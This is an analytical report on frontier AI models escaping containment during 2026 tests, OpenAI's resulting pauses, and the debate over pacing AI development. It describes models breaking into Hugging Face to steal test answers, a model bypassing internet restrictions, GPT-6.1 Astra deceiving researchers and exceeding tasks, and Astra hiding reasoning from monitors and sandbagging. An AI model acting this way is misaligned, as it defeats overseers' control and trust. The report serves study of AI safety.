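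In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, with some of their safeguards turned down. Without being told to, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal answers to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part days later. Anthropic then found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents.

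OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

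### A record of delays

The incident and Astra's hacking abilities led to several overlapping delays, so the periods below can't be added together. The last two delays came after Astra's release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held up | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Varied, with many still paused on 18 August | Weak containment |
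| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Weak containment and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | Weak containment, and too little evidence of alignment |
| 7 August to 3 September | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | 27 days from announcement to release | Dangerous abilities |
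| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Weak containment |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Cancelled | Unwanted behaviour |

The September pause began after an internal research model bypassed a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI could now detect an escape in minutes rather than days, but it could not yet rely on the automatic shutdown to end one.

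In October, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). By November, it had built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of alignment tests stopping a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The company had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help. But in tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive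 researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. In August, it had written that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". The requirements also slow some people's work after release, because Astra's monitoring can misclassify legitimate activity as misbehaviour and interrupt it, especially when the model has worked on a task for a long time.

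### Would interpretability have shortened these delays?

OpenAI did not start any of these delays mainly because a model had done something nobody could explain. After the Hugging Face incident, it knew the models had been trying to cheat on a test. Most of the repairs were to networks and permissions, which people designed and can inspect, and a complete explanation of the models would not have closed any of the gaps they had escaped through.

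Opacity did make those gaps in containment matter more. If OpenAI could have established from a model's internals that it would never try to escape, fixing weak containment would have been less urgent. Nobody can establish that with today's tools, so companies have to assume that a capable model might try.

Interpretability could most plausibly have shortened the delay to the largest training run. OpenAI was waiting partly for more evidence of alignment, which it gathered from smaller training runs and behavioural tests. A well-tested tool for detecting bad intentions inside a model might have provided some of that evidence sooner. OpenAI would still have had to secure the training environment, so the run might not have restarted before 28 August.

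Interpretability would probably not have sped up Astra's release much. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and a way to read a model's abilities from its weights might have shortened that time. But the company was already building the safeguards that such a model would need, so an earlier answer would have saved time only if Astra had turned out to be less dangerous.

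Better diagnosis might have helped more with the model that escaped in September. OpenAI decided not to resume training it and planned a new run with improvements to alignment. Engineers may not know whether they have removed a tendency from a trained network or only hidden it, so they may have to throw away the whole run. OpenAI might have discarded the model as a precaution even with a better diagnosis.

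It is harder to say whether behaviour that OpenAI couldn't explain held up GPT-6.1 Astra. The public accounts describe what the model did, but not why it fell short of OpenAI's standards. If OpenAI didn't know why, comparing the model's internals with those of GPT-6 Astra might have helped find the cause and allowed the release to go ahead.

Whether poor understanding would delay a release would depend on how quickly OpenAI could train a replacement. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* states that most of GPT-6.1's training can be done within a week. If so, it may be faster to change the training and try again than to spend two weeks diagnosing the problem, as in the hypothetical project where seven rounds of guessing took as long as four careful ones. The post concludes, more worryingly, that pauses in training won't mean much if companies can produce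 a much better model so quickly.

Interpretability can also delay a model's release by revealing faults that tests missed. Suppose a company knows of a fault in half of its models, and a new interpretability tool saves ten days of diagnosis on each of these, an average of five days per model. If the tool also reveals a hidden fault in one model in four, and each takes 30 days to fix, it adds an average of 7.5 days per model. The company would then release its models 2.5 days later on average, but with fewer faults.

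Poor understanding could easily have delayed Astra. The model often recognised when it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, so suppressing that recognition might have raised some of its reassuring scores of 0%. OpenAI's alignment tests can now block a model from internal use, so even one higher score might have delayed Astra by weeks.

OpenAI may soon need to explain its models' behaviour earlier in development as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company regards full safety cases as a distant goal, partly because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody planned. Under such a rule, a company that couldn't explain a model's behaviour might have to stop training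 it, instead of finishing the run and then deciding whether to release the model. Interpretability would then be worth more to the company, since each day spent diagnosing a problem could leave an expensive run idle.

### Models released with unexplained behaviour

Companies have often released models before they could explain the models' test results. When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported in their system card that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI thought o4-mini did worse because smaller models know less, and that o3 made more false claims partly because it made more claims overall, but it wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

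A month later, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they usually drifted towards discussing consciousness, and often towards expressing gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this or expected it, and released the model without knowing why it happened. The behaviour did little obvious harm, and investigating every unexpected behaviour before release might delay a model indefinitely.

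GPT-6 Astra is a more serious case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists among the most important facts about the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and its reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. It could also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggested that the length of task it could manage this way might have grown about tenfold.

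OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning. This control grew during reinforcement learning, as did the model's ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused the increase in control by directly rewarding or punishing what the model wrote in its chain of thought. It was also quite confident that changes to the architecture were not responsible, despite reports that Astra's design let it do more of its reasoning internally.

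OpenAI released Astra because its tests suggested that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, so there should be less misbehaviour to catch. This argument is weakened because some of the tests relied on the same written reasoning. In the simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. If Astra had misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning had revealed this only half as often, the number of serious cases the monitor found would have fallen from 73 to about 36, close to the 34 it actually found.

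Other results are harder to discount for this reason. Astra's attempts to get round warnings, or to attack nearby systems, would have been visible in its actions. The evidence that it could evade monitors also comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. So Astra probably behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in many situations, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

When Astra came out, the AI Security Institute also didn't know how well one of its tests predicted the model's behavior in the real world. It had given Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute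 was still running experiments to find out how far this had influenced its decisions. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

Transformer, a publication about AI, described Astra as a model with dangerous hacking abilities that researchers can't understand or confidently control. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after releasing the model to the public. Among other changes, it explained at greater length that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model would be reliable elsewhere.

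## Should AI development slow down until models are better understood?

OpenAI released Astra without knowing why the model had become harder to monitor. Some people think companies should hold back more capable models until researchers understand the existing ones better. Others think that delay leads to avoidable deaths and helps China. The leaders of the largest AI companies have not proposed stopping altogether, but several favour *pacing*, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up.

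### How Dario Amodei came to favour pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not ask for a general slowdown in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop, and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected researchers to have a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, powerful AI would arrive three to nine years before the tool for checking it.

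Anthropic also set a nearer-term goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It is still far from that goal. In its own auditing game, auditors without the training data usually missed the motive planted in the model, even with the newest tool.

Amodei argued that the opacity of AI models also makes the danger hard to prove. If nobody can see a model planning to deceive people, the debate depends on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find laughable. To gain time, he proposed more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exporting chips to China. He thought the export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

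By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

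Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

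In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, and each would add time at a different point:

| Proposed rule for companies near the frontier | Where it would mainly add time |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Testing |
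| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Testing and approval |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Nowhere much, unless they find a problem |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | Development of the next model |
| No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Whichever stage the rule blocks |

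His argument for pacing depends on four claims:

1. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a very capable model is safe.
2. Capabilities are improving so fast that a failure could soon be catastrophic.
3. Researchers would use extra time to reduce the risk substantially.
4. Companies and governments can gain that time without letting an authoritarian state take the lead.

Models' ability to recognise tests and the mixed record of interpretability tools are good evidence for the first claim. METR's measurements at Anthropic support the second claim's point about speed, but its point about catastrophe is a forecast. The last two claims, about what a slowdown would achieve, are harder to assess.

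### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

The employees asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances. They wanted the option to slow down later, because competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, though ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the request that way.

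Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped labs would start designing these tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

Nate Soares, who had earlier argued for keeping some interpretability findings private, considered the statement too weak. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, partly because developers grow their models without understanding them. They want an international ban that includes monitoring large collections of AI chips.

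A limit on chips could gain far more time than a short delay. Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away, that training computation grows fourfold a year, and that better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computation each year. Together, these make progress equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computation each year. If governments froze the computation, algorithms alone would take more than twice as long to reach the same point:

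5 × ln(12) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 11.3 years

The gain would be smaller if AI made algorithms improve faster. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw publishing research into more powerful methods. That would address part of the problem but stop a lot of ordinary science.

### The case for going faster

The best-known argument against slowing down comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that allowing these preventable deaths is "a form of murder". He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If AI is similar, the public loses far more from a delay than the companies do.

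A related movement, *effective accelerationism*, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that nature favours structures that capture and use energy well, and that civilisation should keep growing in this way instead of letting a few people control its technology. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but the physics does little to support the conclusion, because a tendency in nature isn't necessarily something people ought to want.

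A stronger argument is that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try something until they can show it is harmless. Such a rule prevents the small mistakes that teach people how to avoid or survive bigger ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long made a similar case for "permissionless innovation", in which people may experiment by default and governments deal with harms as they appear. On this view, opacity is a reason to use AI more widely, because nobody can work out its faults in advance.

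Accelerationists also say that rules protect large companies from small ones. The EU's data protection law offers some evidence. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. Amodei's rules would spare most start-ups because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but they would still raise the cost of catching up with Anthropic.

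Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. At a conference in September 2026, he called safety an engineering problem that companies can manage with good enough test environments (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). He said a company can hold back a product if it can't confirm that the product is safe, and he saw no need for new laws. Days later, he put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero, though he had recently told companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

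Nvidia sells the chips that frontier companies need, so Huang has an interest in fast development. His advice about releases also doesn't address the danger that worries Amodei most. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of them was unreleased, so holding back a product would not have prevented the break-in.

### What would a delay have to achieve?

Andreessen is right that delay can cost lives, and rough numbers show how large the benefits must be to justify it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that slowing AI by six weeks postpones this by six weeks. The delay then costs about 3.5 million lives. If it also lowers the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive today, it saves more lives than it costs when

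reduction in risk > 3.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04%

To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year's work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is zero should reject any delay for this reason.

This probably overstates the harm of delay. New medicines also need trials and factories, and pacing frontier models would not directly slow those. Amodei told the same conference that people were getting only 5–10% of the potential value from existing AI, so adoption could keep growing during a slowdown. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. But it counts only deaths, and a slowdown could also keep people poor or ill for longer.

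### The claim that the problem was already solved

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged in written evidence to a UK House of Lords inquiry into large language models that supporters of safety rules often mention the black-box problem, but said recent advances had "resolved" it. If that were true, it would be pointless to delay AI until people understand it.

Researchers who study the inside of models rejected the claim, and the evidence clearly supported them. That year, Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the typical neuron in a small language model. The company's work with sparse autoencoders found thousands of readable concepts, but in a model with only one layer. Amodei wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that its researchers don't understand how their own creations work.

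Andreessen Horowitz didn't need this claim to argue against safety rules, because Wildavsky's argument for learning from use works best when people don't understand a technology. But a legislator who believed the claim would have seen little reason to support interpretability research or to ask companies for other evidence of safety.

### Would extra time produce understanding?

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is only partly convincing. Biologists learned much of what they know about how cells switch genes on and off by studying bacteria, and interpretability researchers developed sparse autoencoders and first studied induction heads in tiny models. With more time in 2023, they might have better tools today. But they could not have learned from those models how to test a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour, so Amodei is probably right that time is more useful now.

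Researchers already have plenty of models to study. Cammarata was still making discoveries in 2026 about an image network more than ten years old. If people understand as little about top models as Jacob Hilton estimates, researchers could spend many years studying today's models, even if nobody trained another.

A slowdown could still delay understanding by depriving researchers of better tools. AI agents now do much of the fault-finding in other models, and the fairly small model used in AuditBench sometimes missed a fault even when it had the evidence. Anthropic has adopted a rule that avoids part of this problem. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but its safety and security teams can use the model immediately.

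The number of people working on safety may matter more than a short delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If 200 people work on safety, a six-week delay gives them about 23 person-years of work. Adding 100 people provides another 100 person-years every year, though newcomers take time to become useful.

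Amodei said the six-week delay was meant to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal, so interpretability is not its main purpose. Security engineers can protect weights that nobody understands, so the delay could be useful even if researchers learned nothing new about how models work.

### Can a few companies slow everyone down?

If a leading company delays its next model and its rivals do not slow down, they can overtake it. The next advance in the world's most capable models is therefore delayed by the length of the company's delay or its lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter. A company that is three months ahead delays that advance by six weeks if it waits six weeks, but by only three months if it waits a year.

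Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So Anthropic alone can't gain the extra year or two he wants. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company caught up. In 2025, he had hoped for a lead of one or two years, which would have allowed a longer slowdown.

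Rivals may respond to a delay by slowing down too, or by speeding up to win customers. Companies that learn from the leader's models may also slow down when the leader does. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI published its own proposals for limits. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% that day, which suggests investors did not react badly, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

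The debate over whether a company should stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA) also centers on the effect on rivals. Häggström (2026) supports the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which links to an essay against it by Scott Alexander and replies by Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin. A unilateral stop would gain only a few months if nobody else changed course, but it could gain much more if a leading company's decision to stop persuaded governments to act. Häggström also argues on moral grounds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

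Häggström is especially unimpressed by Anthropic's 14-day wait. If AI goes through six more generations before people lose control of it, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the waits would delay that loss of control by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the time he says researchers need.

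But researchers don't stop work during a wait, because they can still use the previous model. If the new model would make their research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs them

time lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

The table shows the total over six generations for two invented values of s.

| Length of each wait | No progress during waits | New model doubles research speed | New model adds 25% to research speed |
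|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

Even a 90-day wait would gain a full year only if each new model made research about three times as fast as the last. The rule would therefore do little to slow ordinary progress, but it would have a larger effect if recursive self-improvement became rapid, which is when Amodei most wants it.

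### Can people learn safety from use?

Wildavsky and Thierer have a good case when faults are common. OpenAI's tests missed ChatGPT's flattery, but users noticed it within days. In a service with a million conversations a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 100 times a day, so engineers can collect examples and check whether a repair works.

A fault that affects one conversation in a billion would appear about once every three years. Nobody may ever notice it if it only annoys someone, but if it causes a disaster, the disaster may be the first evidence that the fault exists. In that case, more use would reveal the fault sooner only because the disaster would happen sooner.

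People also have to measure how well a deployed model works. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, but doctors learned little about its accuracy until someone compared its alerts with patients' outcomes.

The Hugging Face break-in could support either side. It did little damage and persuaded Amodei to change his policy, so accelerationists can reasonably say that the industry learned from a small mistake. Small failures like this may often precede large ones, but they help people prevent the large ones only if people find a shared cause. Causes are harder to find in opaque models, and a model that behaved well until it could do serious harm would give no early warning.

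Wildavsky thought people should try to prevent dangers they can predict with confidence, and otherwise build up the ability to recover. Much of the argument over the pace of AI development is about whether people could recover from the failures Amodei describes. Nobody can settle this by looking at the faults of chatbots, because people have recovered from all of them.

### Who should set the pace?

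Some critics agree with Amodei about the danger but don't want him to decide how to respond. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators inside an AI company who lack that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. He thinks that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

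Anthropic's redactions of METR's report lend some support to this worry. But METR still published its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, which was unflattering to a company that had called for pacing. In his second essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf by calling for mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a model. Until that becomes law, Anthropic can still change its own rules.

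In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while encouraging other companies to copy its safety practices. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He still supports Amodei's position that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules.

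Sam Altman and Greg Brockman give a different reason for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They write that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans, to preserve their freedom and control over the future. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI also wants companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

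In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. If the term means the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, companies could forecast before a large training run whether a model would pass the limit. But perplexity in that sense doesn't show whether a model will try to escape a test.

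### What had been agreed by December 2026

Most of what existed in early December was voluntary or still a proposal:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic had begun, and a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment |
| Delay to training Anthropic's next model | In effect until at least January 2027 |
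| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | In effect at Anthropic until it improves its tools for detecting misuse |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days required by law | Proposed by Amodei |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Proposed by OpenAI |
| US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents | Announced by the White House in September 2026 |

Some governments have also passed binding laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws directly limits how fast a company may improve its models.

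Congress might still weaken the state laws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether federal law should override them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, while President Trump has opposed stricter regulation. Lotz also reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Anthropic plans to decide in January whether its safety work has progressed enough to begin training, and no law requires it to wait longer.
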